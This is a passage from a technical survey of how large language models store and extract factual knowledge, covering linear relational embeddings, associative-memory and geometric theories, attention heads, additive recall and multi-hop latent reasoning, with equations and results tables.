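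In *The Structure of Relation Decoding Linear Operators in Large Language Models*, Christ, Csiszárik and colleagues (2025) applied each relation's map to the subjects of every other relation. Some maps scored above 70% on relations they were not made for. The overlap was clear, for example, among the maps for the gender that the model associates with an occupation, a university degree and a character trait. The researchers conclude that the maps extract broad properties, such as "gender" or "country of X", rather than distinct relations.

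They also compressed all 47 maps, with about 788 million parameters, into a shared structure with less than one million, and faithfulness improved. The comparison favors the compressed version because they trained it on the correct answers, whereas each original map came from eight examples. On new subjects from a larger set of 79 relations, the compressed maps averaged 42%, against 30% for always guessing the most common answer. The overlap between maps is better evidence, and it suggests that a successful LRE for capitals doesn't imply that the vector stores the capital in a separate part.

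### Why some attributes are easier to read

In OLMo 3 7B, the LRE for a country's capital had a faithfulness of 87.5%, while the LRE for a person's father had 7.5%. The first figure comes from fewer than ten test countries. Rohweder and colleagues asked whether they could predict such differences in faithfulness without using the relation.

They adapted the Jacobian lens, which reads from a vector what a model is disposed to say. Their version, the entity lens, puts the entity $e$ in the neutral prompt "{} is known for" and uses Jacobians from other entities of the same type:

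$$\text{lens}(e) = \text{mean}_i\,[J_i (s_e - s_i)]$$

The subtraction is meant to remove what the entities have in common. For Russia, it should remove "Europe" and leave "vodka" or "Kremlin". The researchers recorded how highly the lens ranked the model's own answer to each question. Across 28 relations, the typical rank predicted the faithfulness of the LRE, with a correlation of 0.74, or 0.78 after they controlled for the number of subjects per answer and the frequency of the answer tokens.

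An attribute's readability seems to depend largely on how strongly the model associates it with the entity, since the lens never receives the question. When writing freely, the model mentioned a city's country 96% of the time and a person's mother 10% of the time.

The correlation was lower in six other models, ranging from 0.43 in GPT-J to 0.69 in Gemma 2 9B. In Qwen3 8B, the ordinary logit lens predicted faithfulness better (0.79 against 0.66), and the entity lens reached 0.66 only after the team put a line break before the prompt. The attributes rate, which Geva and colleagues used to study enrichment, had a near-zero or negative correlation in all seven models. A vector can evidently encode many words related to an entity without making particular facts easy to read.

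The subtraction can also hide an attribute that the comparison people share. For French speakers, replacing eight non-French comparison people with eight French ones moved the token "French" from a median rank of 47 to 665. A version without the subtraction avoids this problem, and it predicted faithfulness about as well.

The table gives results for OLMo 3 7B, with lens scores converted to approximate ranks.

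| Attribute | Subjects per answer | LRE faithfulness | Median rank in the entity lens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country's capital | 1.0 | 87.5% | 7 |
| Athlete's sport | 63.6 | 95% | 17 |
| Landmark's continent | 189.4 | 92% | 270 |
| Person's university | 1.3 | 59% | 24,000 |
| Person's father | 1.0 | 7.5% | 5,100 |
| Company's chief executive | 1.0 | 5% | 32,000 |

The lens ranks continents poorly, but a map can still be faithful for them without extracting much from the vector, because there are only a handful to choose from. For parents and chief executives, there are hundreds of possible answers, and nearly every subject has a different one.

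For 54 of 91 people, the model's first answer token for their university was "University", so a map gets credit for predicting a word that doesn't identify the university. The maps for presidents' birth and election years at first scored 100%, because both the model and the map were predicting a space. After a correction, the scores were 74% and 79%.

Some failures occur because the entity's vector doesn't contain the right attribute. For the actor Barry Sobel, the lens's top tokens included "Jewish" and "Israel", which suit the Brazilian rabbi Henry Sobel better. The figure for fathers also includes people whose father's name the model may not have learned, in which case their vectors may contain nothing that a map could use. Missing knowledge can't fully explain the low scores, though, because Hernandez and colleagues tested only facts that GPT-J had learned and still found no map for chief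 executives.

### Frequency and the training text

How often a fact appears in training may explain part of this variation. In *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025) counted how often subjects and their attributes occurred together in the training data of two earlier OLMo models and GPT-J. In the OLMo models, the average count for a relation had a correlation of 0.82 with the causality of its LRE. The frequency of the subjects alone or the attributes alone predicted causality less well.

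Causality was consistently above 0.9 once the pairs in a relation had occurred together about 1,000 times on average in OLMo-7B, 2,000 times in GPT-J and 4,000 times in OLMo-1B. In the OLMo models, where the team could test eight checkpoints, this held even early in training, so the amount of exposure seems to matter more than its timing. A statistical model could also use LRE measurements from OLMo-7B to estimate how often an attribute appeared in the training data, and its estimates were within a factor of ten about 70% of the time.

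But frequent exposure isn't necessary for recall. A star and its constellation occurred together only about 21 times on average. OLMo-7B named the right constellation 84% of the time when given a few examples, but the LRE's causality was 44%. Merullo and colleagues also observed frequencies without changing them, and frequent facts tend to involve famous entities and common words. In OLMo 3 7B, Rohweder and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.46 between co-occurrence and LRE faithfulness, though they used a different measure of LRE quality and counted whole documents.

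A model can memorize a fact without being able to use it. Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models: Part 3.1*, used synthetic biographies to study when a model can extract facts it has memorized. Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2026), in *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers*, report a related gap between what a model recalls and what linear probes can read from its vectors. They trained a one-layer model on about 184,000 sentences, with five phrasings for each relation, until it recalled 99.4% of the facts. Linear probes could read 71% of the attributes from the embeddings of an entity's name, but only 52% from the vectors after the layer. The team attributes this drop to training, which pushes the layer's output at the name to predict the next word of the sentence, usually not the attribute.

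### Whether a linear map exists

A low LRE score means that one procedure, using eight examples, did not find a good map. It doesn't mean that there is none. Valer, Gresele and colleagues (2026), in *Relational Linear Properties in Language Models*, test a definition that doesn't depend on the procedure. Let $f(s)$ be the model's vector for a text $s$ by itself, $q$ a question and $Y$ a set of possible answers. The answer is linearly readable from $f(s)$ if there are weights $w_y$ and constants $b_y$ such that, for every text $s$ and every answer $y$ in $Y$,

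$$p(y \mid s, q; Y) = \frac{\exp(w_y \cdot f(s) + b_y)}{\sum_{y' \in Y} \exp(w_{y'} \cdot f(s) + b_{y'})}$$

The left side is the probability the model gives to $y$ after reading the question, counting only answers in $Y$. The right side uses a vector computed before the model read the question.

This definition gives "contains the attribute" an exact meaning that differs slightly from the everyday one, because the model's answer doesn't have to be true. For example, Llama 3.1 8B was bad at telling subjective statements from objective ones, but a linear probe could roughly recover its wrong answers. A model that gives the same probabilities for every text also meets the definition trivially, with all the weights at zero.

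No experiment can check every text, so Valer and colleagues measure how far the two sides differ on a sample of texts. For sentence tense, the KL divergence (zero for a perfect match) was about 0.02 in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.23 in Gemma 2 2B. Rewording the question could change the result. Linear readability is therefore a matter of degree, and each measurement applies to a particular model, layer and wording.

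For entities, Ravfogel and colleagues trained linear probes on five pretrained models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, with many more examples than an LRE uses. They scored each probe by the average of 1 divided by the rank of the correct token. For attributes of people, the score was 0.44 at the embeddings and 0.69 at the best layer, which was usually in the second half of the network. On a separate set of facts that the models had learned, the probes ranked the correct token first 53% to 55% of the time, compared with 14% to 18% for always choosing the most common answer. Many attributes can therefore be read linearly, but these results don't show that the models use them in that form.

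### Storing facts in the weights

Knowing that a vector contains an attribute doesn't explain where the model stored it. One theory treats the model's matrices as associative memories, which return a stored output vector when given the matching input. Nichani, Lee and Bietti (2024), in *Understanding Factual Recall in Transformers via Associative Memories*, start with a single matrix. If $e_x$ is the vector for an input $x$ and $u_{f(x)}$ is the vector for its answer, the matrix stores every pair as a sum:

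$$W = \sum_x u_{f(x)}\, e_x^{\top}$$

When all the vectors have length 1, multiplying the matrix by one of the inputs gives

$$W e_x = u_{f(x)} + \sum_{x' \neq x} (e_{x'} \cdot e_x)\, u_{f(x')}$$

The first term is the right answer, and the rest is interference from every other stored pair. Random vectors with many dimensions are almost perpendicular, so the products $e_{x'} \cdot e_x$ are small and the interference mostly cancels. A matrix with $d^2$ parameters can then store roughly $d^2$ pairs, ignoring logarithmic factors and provided every input has a different answer. If the input vectors had to be exactly perpendicular, it could store only $d$.

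Nichani and colleagues extend this to a one-layer transformer that must learn $R$ facts about each of $S$ subjects. In one construction, attention adds the vectors for "France" and "capital", and an MLP maps the sum to "Paris". The number of parameters the MLP needs is roughly proportional to $SR$, the total number of facts. Another construction has no MLP. Attention's matrices associate "France" with all its attributes and "capital" with all the capitals, and "Paris" scores highest because it is the only answer in both groups. When the team trained small models, attention and MLP parameters could partly substitute for each other, so the task doesn't determine which component stores a fact.

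The paper also proves that no method can do much better, since a model needs enough bits to specify all the facts. *Physics of Language Models: Part 3.3* (Allen-Zhu and Li, 2024) measured about 2 bits of factual knowledge per parameter in trained models. At that rate, a 7-billion-parameter model could store 14 billion bits, which Allen-Zhu and Li estimate is more than English Wikipedia and textbooks contain.

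The proofs for associative memory assume that the embeddings are random and fixed, and that each relation has its own set of answers. In practice, models learn their embeddings, and relations can share answers because the same woman can be one person's mother and another's wife.

### Storing facts in the entity's vector

Ravfogel and colleagues drop both assumptions. In their theory, which they call geometric, an entity's vector combines codes for all its attributes, and a small MLP selects the one needed to answer the question.

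Suppose there are two relations, mother (number 1) and father (number 2), and every name has a code of two numbers, each $1$ or $-1$. Let Maria be $(1, -1)$ and Leopold $(-1, -1)$. Mozart's embedding puts the two codes side by side and ends with a zero, giving $(1, -1, -1, -1, 0)$. The embedding for "mother" is zero except for the relation's number in the last place, $(0, 0, 0, 0, 1)$. Attention adds the two:

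$$(1, -1, -1, -1, 1)$$

The MLP must now return the first block and silence the second. It computes a penalty for each block, equal to twice the difference between the block's number and the relation's number. For "mother", the penalty is 0 for block 1 and 2 for block 2. With $v_\ell$ for the code in block $\ell$ and $p_\ell$ for its penalty, the output is

$$\sum_{\ell} \left( [v_\ell - p_\ell]_+ - [-v_\ell - p_\ell]_+ \right)$$

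where the penalty applies to each number in the code and $[\;]_+$ replaces negative numbers with zero.

| Block | Code | Penalty | $[v - p]_+$ | $[-v - p]_+$ | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (mother) | $(1, -1)$ | 0 | $(1, 0)$ | $(0, 1)$ | $(1, -1)$ |
| 2 (father) | $(-1, -1)$ | 2 | $(0, 0)$ | $(0, 0)$ | $(0, 0)$ |

The sum is $(1, -1)$, the code for Maria. In block 2, the penalty pushes every number below zero, so that block adds nothing to the sum. If the question is about the father, the penalties are swapped and the output is $(-1, -1)$, the code for Leopold. Nothing in the MLP is specific to Mozart, Maria or Leopold, so adding another composer only requires a new embedding.

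With $N$ possible attributes, the codes must be long enough to tell apart. Ravfogel and colleagues prove that $6 \log_2 N$ numbers are sufficient. The product of a code with itself is then $6 \log_2 N$, while its product with any other code is at most $4.5 \log_2 N$, so the right attribute always scores highest. With $R$ blocks and one place for the relation's number, the embedding needs

$$d = 6R \log_2 N + 1$$

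dimensions. For 4,096 attributes and 8 relations, that is $6 \times 8 \times 12 + 1 = 577$. Doubling the number of attributes adds only 48. This is enough space, but not the minimum. The team's trained models memorized 16 relations with 128 dimensions, whereas the formula gives 1,153.

Although $d$ grows slowly, each entity still needs its own embedding, so the total number of parameters grows with the number of facts, much as in the other theory. Here, however, the facts are stored in the embedding table, and the MLP stays small.

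### A frozen MLP and new facts

To test whether training produces this kind of solution, Ravfogel and colleagues trained one-layer models on random facts about 4,096 entities. They then fitted a linear map for each relation from the entities' embeddings to their attributes, froze the whole model, and invented a new set of random facts. For each entity, they calculated the shortest embedding that the same maps would send to the new attributes, and put it into the model.

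With no further training, the frozen MLP answered a substantial share of questions about facts it had never encountered. An MLP that stored the original facts should have failed. As a control, the team trained models with random, fixed embeddings. These could also memorize facts but needed more dimensions, and their accuracy on the new facts was near chance. The result therefore depends on whether a model can learn its embeddings, and both forms of storage are possible.

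The two kinds of model also make different mistakes when they are too small for the task. In a model with learned embeddings and 59% accuracy, 84% of the wrong answers were attributes of the right entity but for the wrong relation, like naming Mozart's father when asked for his mother. In a model with fixed embeddings and similar accuracy, the share was 39%. The team has not yet looked for this pattern in pretrained language models.

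### Both forms in one model

Rohweder and colleagues suggest that the two theories may describe different stages of the same process. A large model has no single embedding for "Pietro Mennea" that could store his attributes, only embeddings for the four word pieces in his name. It has to turn the combined pieces into a vector that contains his sport and nationality. The early MLPs could do this by acting as associative memories, which need more parameters to store more facts. The geometric theory would then describe the enriched vector and how the model selects one attribute from it. Ravfogel and colleagues likewise expect that in real models the geometric structure might emerge in intermediate layers, particularly for names of several tokens.

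This combination fits the finding that Pythia needs several MLP layers to map athletes' names to sports, after which a linear probe can read the sport. It also fits the rise in linear readability through the middle layers of pretrained models. But neither result shows that the later layers of those models are general selectors. To show that, the frozen MLP test would have to work in those models too, with new facts written into the middle-layer vectors of real entities.

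The one-layer experiments also use random facts, all equally common and unrelated. In real text, a person's birthplace, nationality and native language are strongly correlated, so a model could save space by overlapping their codes. The LRE experiments suggest that this happens, since a map made for one relation often works for another. An enriched vector is therefore probably not divided into neat blocks like those in the toy example.

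A vector also can't hold the answer to every possible question. In Ravfogel and colleagues' construction, the number of dimensions needed to store the answers to chains of $k$ relations, such as the mother of someone's wife, grows with $R^k$. If the model writes out each intermediate answer, it can look up the next entity's vector instead, and the number of dimensions needed hardly grows with $k$.

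Ravfogel and colleagues prove that, even in one layer, attention can do the selecting instead of an MLP, with one head per relation. Each head attends to the entity only when the question names that head's relation, and then copies the matching block.

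## Extracting the requested attribute

To complete "Beats Music is owned by", the model has to predict "Apple" at the position of "by". The vector at "Music" may already encode the company's owner, its line of business and many other attributes. Extraction transfers only the requested attribute, here the owner, to the position where the model predicts its answer.

Extraction could work in two ways. If "Apple" is already prominent in the vector at "Music", an attention head only has to copy it. If "Apple" can only be derived from that vector, some component has to compute it during extraction, and that component's weights contain part of the fact.

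### Blocking attention to the entity

Only attention moves information between positions, so blocking it should reveal when the transfer happens. Geva and colleagues call this method attention knockout. Before a head turns its scores for earlier positions into attention weights, it adds a mask $M$. To stop position $r$ from reading position $c$ at layer $\ell$, they set

$$M_{rc}^{\ell,h} = -\infty \quad \text{for every head } h$$

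The weight on $c$ becomes zero, and the weights on the other positions grow to make up the difference.

In both GPT-2 and GPT-J, blocking attention from the last position to the entity's name cut the probability of the answer by up to 60%, with the greatest effect in the middle and upper layers. Blocking attention to the other words cut the probability by 35% to 45%, with the greatest effect in earlier layers. The relation therefore reaches the last position before the information about the entity does, and this order was the same whether the entity or the relation came first in the prompt. The last position's vector can already indicate that the question is about an owner by the time that position reads from "Music".

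Even the most damaging block left the answer with about 40% of its original probability. Some information could still have arrived through layers outside the blocked window or through words such as "owned".

### What arrives at the last position

Knockout shows that important information moves, but not that this information is the attribute. Geva and colleagues therefore applied the logit lens to each attention layer's output at the last position. They counted an extraction event when the top token matched the model's final prediction.

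In GPT-2, 68.2% of queries had an extraction event in at least one attention layer, compared with 31.3% for MLP layers. Blocking attention to the entity's name reduced the attention rate to 30.2%. Blocking attention to everything except the last subject token and the last position reduced it to 44.4%, so these two positions provide much but not all of the information used for extraction. In the nearly one third of queries that had no attention extraction event even without blocking, several layers may each have raised the answer's score without any of them ranking it first.

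The team also checked whether attention only copies a token that is already prominent in the vector at the last subject token. For each extraction event, they looked up the attribute's rank in that vector. The average rank was 999.5, which is in the top 2% of a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens but far from first, so they concluded that attention does more than copy.

This conclusion depends on the logit lens, which can miss an attribute that the model represents in coordinates other than the output's. In Pythia, for example, the attention head that helps carry an athlete's sport to the last position converts it into the output's coordinates, but doesn't need to store information about particular athletes. A few extreme cases can also make an average rank high. The result is good evidence against literal copying, but it doesn't establish how much of the fact is stored in the head's weights.

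### Facts in attention heads

To look for facts in the heads themselves, Geva and colleagues computed what each head would do if it read a token's embedding directly:

$$G^{\ell,h} = E\, W_{VO}^{\ell,h}\, E^{\top}$$

Here $E$ is the embedding matrix, and the matrix $W_{VO}$ determines what the head writes. Each row of $G$ corresponds to one input token and ranks all the tokens the head could promote in response. The team counted a head as encoding a fact if the attribute ranked in the top ten for any token of the entity's name. They found such a head for 30.2% of extraction events in GPT-2 and 39.3% in GPT-J. In GPT-2, the mappings were spread over 150 heads, mostly in layers 24 to 45, and the most frequently used heads encoded hundreds of them.

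These heads can store facts themselves, which complicates the popular summary of factual recall that MLPs store facts and attention moves them. If a head's weights map a token of a product's name to the name of its maker, the head stores that association in much the same sense as an MLP neuron could. This agrees with the theoretical result that a small transformer can store facts in either component. MLPs also sometimes produce the answer at the last position.

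The test is only approximate, however, because in a real run, heads in the upper layers read vectors that many earlier layers have changed, not embeddings. Even with a generous criterion, most extraction events had no matching head. The analysis is also based only on the weights, so it doesn't show that the model would lose a fact if the mapping were removed.

### Adding up partial evidence

*Summing Up The Facts* (Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda, 2023) describes a less selective process than the standard account, in which the last position uses the relation to pick out the right attribute. When Pythia 2.8B is given a prompt such as "Fact: The Colosseum is in the country of", some of its components promote things associated with the Colosseum, such as Italy and Rome. Others promote countries, such as Italy and Spain. The model predicts "Italy" because both groups promote it.

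To measure this support, they used direct logit attribution. The final vector is a sum of what all the components wrote, so each component's contribution to a token's logit can be calculated separately. Chughtai and colleagues went further and divided each attention head's contribution according to the position it came from. Apart from the rescaling that precedes the output, the contribution of head $h$ to the logit of token $a$ from position $c$ is

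$$A_{Nc}^{h}\,\left(x_c\, W_{VO}^{h}\right) \cdot u_a$$

where $N$ is the last position, $A_{Nc}^{h}$ is the attention weight, $x_c$ is the vector at position $c$ and $u_a$ is the output vector for $a$.

A head counts as a *subject head* if the entity's tokens contribute more than ten times as much to its support for the right answer as the relation's tokens do. These heads extract the same kind of attribute whatever the question. For example, when the prompt is "Michael Jordan is from the country of", a subject head still promotes "basketball".

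A *relation head* has the reverse ratio and promotes many possible answers, such as a range of countries, largely regardless of the entity. Patching the most important relation heads did not reduce performance on average, which suggests that they carry little information about the entity, even indirectly.

*Mixed heads* draw on both the entity's tokens and the relation's tokens. What they take from the relation's tokens often favors the right answer too, probably because those tokens have already picked up some information about the entity. The MLPs at the last position behave more like relation heads, raising the scores of many countries without favoring the right one.

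The following logits are invented to show how the sum can be right when every part is wrong.

| Component | Italy | Rome | Spain | France |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subject head | 3.0 | **4.0** | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Relation head | 2.0 | 0.0 | **2.5** | 2.0 |
| Mixed head | 2.0 | **2.5** | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Late MLPs | 1.5 | 0.0 | 1.5 | **2.0** |
| Sum | **8.5** | 6.5 | 5.0 | 5.0 |

The subject head and the mixed head score Rome highest, the relation head scores Spain highest, and the MLPs score France highest. But Italy leads the total by 2, which gives it a probability of 84% among these four tokens after softmax. Without the relation head, Italy and Rome would tie at 6.5. Without the mixed head, Italy would still lead by a wide margin, so an experimenter who removed only that head might conclude that it didn't matter.

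In Pythia, some subject heads clearly favor the correct attribute even on their own. The additive account requires only that several components support the answer independently, that they differ in what else they support, and that their sum is more reliable than any of them alone. Chughtai and colleagues speculate that models tend to use this arrangement because combining several shallow circuits takes fewer successive steps than building one circuit that does everything.

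All of these circuits run from the entity to the attribute. The researchers suggest, on indirect evidence, that this partly explains the reversal curse, in which a model trained on "A is B" fails to learn "B is A". Training on the first sentence strengthens the path from A to B but not the path from B to A.

### Selection or addition

The two accounts differ on what happens to unrequested attributes. If the relation fully determined what attention extracts, "basketball" would never reach the last position when the question was about Jordan's country. In Pythia it does, so any selection is incomplete. But the relation sometimes affects how strongly a subject head attends to the name, so a model can do some selecting and some adding.

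Activation patching with prompts that differ only in the entity would miss part of this process. Relation heads promote countries in both runs, so they seem irrelevant even though they help rule out "Rome".

The evidence for addition has limits. Chughtai and colleagues used a small, handwritten dataset and counted an answer as correct if it was among the model's top ten tokens. They found similar mechanisms in GPT-2 XL, GPT-J and other Pythia models, but studied those only briefly. Preliminary results suggested that relation heads depend more on the entity in larger models, so the heads' roles may be less distinct there. Direct logit attribution also leaves out a head's effects through later layers.

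When Rohweder and colleagues ran an anchor-swapping experiment on a newer model, OLMo 3 7B, the country's vector and the constant term seemed to contribute separately to the answer, which fits the additive account. However, they tested an approximation of the model's computation, not its attention heads.

### Questions with two steps

A harder test is a prompt such as "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition' is". The model has to identify the singer, Stevie Wonder, and then recall his mother, Lula. Stevie Wonder is called the bridge entity. His name is not in the prompt, so the early layers have no last subject token at which to look up his attributes in the usual way.

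Models often fail multi-step questions even when they know the fact needed for each step. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Layer-Order Inversion*, tested Llama 3 8B on questions with two to four steps. Among questions for which the model answered each step correctly on its own, it got 609 right and 420 wrong with two steps, and 275 right and 397 wrong with four.

In *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?* (2024), Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues used 45,595 prompts to look for signs of each step in Llama 2. For the first step, they applied the logit lens at the end of "the singer of 'Superstition'" and measured the log probability of the first token of "Stevie Wonder". They compared this recall score with the score for the same token when the prompt named a different song, such as "Thriller". At each model's best layer, the right song gave the higher score for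 71% of prompts in the 7-billion-parameter model and 78% in the 70-billion-parameter one, compared with 50% expected by chance.

For the second step, they asked whether stronger recall of Stevie Wonder would bring the model closer to the answer it gives when the prompt names him. They changed the vector $x$ slightly in the direction that most increases the recall score $r$:

$$\hat{x}(\alpha) = x + \alpha\, \nabla_x\, r(x)$$

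A prompt counted as evidence for the second step if a small increase in $\alpha$ also made the model's predictions more like those for "The mother of Stevie Wonder is". This happened for 64% of prompts in the smallest model and 61% in the largest. Larger models were therefore better at identifying the bridge entity, but not at using it.

In the smallest model, signs of both steps appeared together in up to 46% of prompts, against 25% expected by chance. This is weaker evidence of a connected process than the 25% baseline suggests, because unrelated outcomes with rates of 71% and 64% would coincide about 45% of the time. Results also varied widely between types of question. In the largest model, both signs appeared more than 64% of the time for 12 of the 52 types. Some of the strongest results involved identifying a country from its president or national anthem.

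### A lookup that comes too late

The order of the layers may explain the failures. If early MLPs do most of the lookup, the model can use them to find a song's singer. But by the time it has identified Stevie Wonder, it may be past the layers that could retrieve his mother's name.

Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024), in *Hopping Too Late*, tested this explanation on six models with questions such as "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is", whose answer is Yoko Ono. They excluded cases that the model still answered correctly when they left out either the song or the word "performer". They then used Patchscopes to find where the bridge entity, John Lennon, and the answer first became readable.

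For questions that the models answered correctly, the intermediate entity (such as John Lennon) was readable at the position that leads to it (such as "Imagine") in 46% to 75% of cases, and the answer was readable at the last position in 71% to 86%. The table gives the average layer at which each first appeared. The last column covers questions that the models got wrong even though they could recall both facts.

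| Model | Layers | Bridge entity at "Imagine" | Answer at last position | Failures fixed by back-patching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 32 | 8.9 | 16.2 | 42% |
| Llama 2 13B | 40 | 7.7 | 16.9 | 36% |
| Llama 3 8B | 32 | 8.9 | 13.5 | 47% |
| Llama 3 70B | 80 | 27.1 | 30.7 | 58% |
| Pythia 6.9B | 32 | 5.4 | 14.1 | 56% |
| Pythia 12B | 36 | 5.0 | 13.5 | 62% |

*Back-patching* takes a vector from a later layer and puts it into an earlier layer at the same position during a second run on the same prompt. This lets the model apply its early layers again, this time to the later vector. The table shows the results for the last position. Back-patching at "Imagine" fixed 32% to 66% of failures.

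These figures show that the models often had enough information to answer, but the figures overstate how often lateness caused the failure. A failure counted as fixed if any combination of source and target layer worked, and a 32-layer model has hundreds of combinations. A useful control would be to make the same number of arbitrary changes to the same vectors. Biran and colleagues don't propose back-patching as a practical way to answer questions, since there is no known way to choose the layers in advance.

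The evidence from timing is mixed. In Llama 3 8B, the bridge entity first appeared at layer 11.9 on average when the model failed, three layers later than when it succeeded. But in Llama 2 13B and Pythia 6.9B, it appeared slightly earlier when the model failed.

Biran and colleagues also found that, on correctly answered questions, MLPs ranked the predicted token first more often than attention did in all six models. In Llama 2 13B, MLPs did so 68.5% of the time and attention 28.8%. Geva and colleagues found the opposite for one-step questions in GPT-2. Late MLPs may contribute more to the answer when a question needs a second lookup, but the comparison can't establish this because the two studies also used different models.

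### Dallas, Texas and Austin

Changing the intermediate answer gives better evidence that a model uses it. Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is". Their map of the model's features showed a path from Dallas to Texas, and from Texas and "capital" to Austin.

To test this path, the researchers suppressed the features for Texas and activated those for California, which they had found by asking the model the same question about Oakland. The model answered "Sacramento". If it had only memorized that Dallas goes with Austin, changing the state should not have produced the capital of California.

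The results of other interventions resemble the additive account of one-step recall. Suppressing the Dallas features led the model to name other state capitals. Suppressing a group of features that promote capitals in general led it to give answers that were not capitals. The capital features seem to favor the right kind of answer, while the Dallas features seem to favor answers connected with the right place.

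The map also contained a more direct connection from Dallas to Austin, which operated alongside the two-step path. Lindsey and colleagues present the example as proof that such a two-step path can exist, not as an estimate of how often the model uses one. Their method gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

### Shortcuts and parallel candidates

A model can use a shortcut to answer correctly without the intermediate step. For example, "Imagine" and "Yoko Ono" often occur in the same texts, so a model could associate them directly. Biran and colleagues removed questions that the model could answer from part of the prompt. This eliminates some shortcuts, but not associations that require the whole question.

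A model may also represent several bridge entities at once. *Distributional reasoning in LLMs* (Shalev, Feder and Goldstein, 2024) uses a question that asks for the first letter of a banana's usual color. In the middle layers of Llama 2 13B, the logit lens showed high scores for "yellow" and lower scores for other colors, such as brown and green. In later layers, the scores for the corresponding first letters followed a similar order.

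They tested the idea on 6,547 questions about celebrities' birthplaces, such as what the calling code is for the country where someone was born. For each type of question, they fitted a linear model that predicted the final scores of the possible answers from the scores of 117 countries in an earlier layer. From about two-thirds of the way through the network, the country scores explained more than half of the variation in the answer scores on average. The same linear models explained over 30% of that variation for invented people, about whom the language model had no facts to recall.

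A memorized link from each celebrity to each answer is therefore unlikely to explain the whole pattern. But Shalev and colleagues did not intervene on the scores, so they showed a correlation between countries and answers, not causation.

For longer questions, the order of steps becomes less clear. Liu and colleagues applied Patchscopes to GPT-J and Llama 3 8B. In four-step questions that Llama answered correctly, the final answer first became readable at the last position at layer 4.24 on average, before the first bridge entity became readable at the subject's position at layer 5.61. This reversal, which they call layer-order inversion, did not occur in two-step questions.

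Liu and colleagues propose that early layers recall many possible entities, including likely answers, and that later attention layers extract the best-supported one. The final answer could then appear before the first intermediate one, which a strict chain wouldn't allow. They found some causal evidence for their proposal in GPT-J. Disrupting early-layer activity at the last few tokens harmed its answers more than disrupting activity at the subject did, and the effect grew with the number of steps. In Llama 3 8B, the last tokens mattered much less than the subject, so GPT-J, the weaker model, seems to rely more on early candidate answers.

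The layer numbers are somewhat uncertain because Patchscopes can be noisy in early layers, and an entity may influence the model before Patchscopes can read it. An answer such as a common language or a large country may also be readable early because the question's wording makes it a good guess. That would still count as a shortcut, but it would not mean the model had already solved the problem.

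### Training on facts that don't exist

Researchers can use invented facts to rule out associations learned from ordinary text. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning (2024)* fine-tuned models including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o on such facts. The models failed to combine two invented facts, but could combine an invented fact with one learned in ordinary training. Success in the mixed case is strong evidence of composition, because no training text could have linked the start of the question to its answer.

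In *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained an eight-layer transformer from scratch to investigate why composition fails. The model learned every fact individually, but its training included two-step questions about only some of them. It could eventually answer new two-step questions if the *second* fact had appeared in two-step questions during training, even if the first had not. If it had seen the second fact only on its own, it kept failing however long the training lasted.

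Their explanation is close to the one in *Hopping Too Late*. When the model answers a one-step question, its lower layers retrieve the answer and its upper layers only convert it into an output, so training doesn't push the upper layers to learn how to look up that fact. In a two-step question, the lower layers identify the bridge entity, and the second lookup has to happen in upper layers that never learned it. Consistent with this, a linear map from layer 5 to the final layer was almost perfect for one-step questions but considerably worse for two-step ones.

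Two changes to the model supported the explanation. Extra training that taught the upper layers to look up individual facts from internal vectors greatly improved performance on the failing cases, although it included no two-step questions. A looped design, in which the upper four layers share their parameters with the lower four, solved every question type the team tested. This design sends the bridge entity through the same lookup layers again, as back-patching does in an ordinary model.

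Even a model that passes such a test may not work through the steps. *Unveiling the Mechanisms of Multi-Hop Reasoning in Transformers via Identity Bridge (2025)* reports that composition also succeeds when the training data includes a small added task, in which the model maps each bridge entity to itself. Ordinary text may offer similar practice whenever a model copies or restates a name, which could help explain why pretrained models combine facts better than models trained on artificial data. But the paper describes the solution in a one-layer model as a shortcut pattern, not step-by-step reasoning.

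### How newer models perform

Larger and more recent models are much better at two-step recall. Greenblatt (2026), in *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning*, tested them on questions such as which element's atomic number equals the age at which Tesla died (86, so radon). The models had to answer without writing out any reasoning. The questions combined facts that rarely occur together, and always guessing the most common answer would score below 5%.

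| Model | Two steps | Three steps |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 9.7% | 3.9% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 31% | 7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 60% | 34% |

Every model scored at or near chance on four-step questions. Gemini's reasoning could not be switched off, so Greenblatt counted any response with visible reasoning as wrong. A small possibility remains that some of Gemini's correct answers involved reasoning that the interface did not return.

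Scale alone may not be enough for smaller models to answer two-step questions. Part 4.2 of *Physics of Language Models*, from November 2026, tested models with 8 billion parameters after training on a trillion tokens. The prompt gave three people's birth years and stated who was born in the same year as whom, so the models only had to follow one link and read off a year, without recalling any facts. None reliably beat the 33.3% expected from guessing. This problem is not inherent to large language models, since Claude Opus 4.5 answered two-step and three-step questions perfectly in a similar test with the facts supplied in tables, when Greenblatt repeated the problem and the tables.

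For the Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 3 Pro results in the table, Greenblatt added meaningless filler, the numbers from 1 to 300, after each question. This raised Gemini's score from 46% to 60% on two-step questions and from 18% to 34% on three-step ones. Repeating the question worked about as well for the most capable models.

Both methods give the model more positions at which to attempt the lookups, but no more layers. A vector at a filler token passes through the same layers as every other vector, so a late lookup there has no more layers in which to finish. However, one of the added positions may identify the bridge entity in an earlier layer than the original position did. A shortage of layers may therefore explain some failures, but these models also fail on questions they have enough layers to answer.

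## What it means to locate a fact

Researchers often write about facts as if each had a place in the model. They might say, for example, that GPT-2 XL keeps the city of the Space Needle in layer 15. Such a statement can mean any of four things:

- *Storage:* the weights of layer 15 encode the link between the Space Needle and Seattle.
- *Transmission:* information that the answer depends on passes through the vectors at layer 15.
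- *Necessity:* the model stops answering "Seattle" if an experimenter disables layer 15.
- *Control:* changing layer 15 changes the answer.

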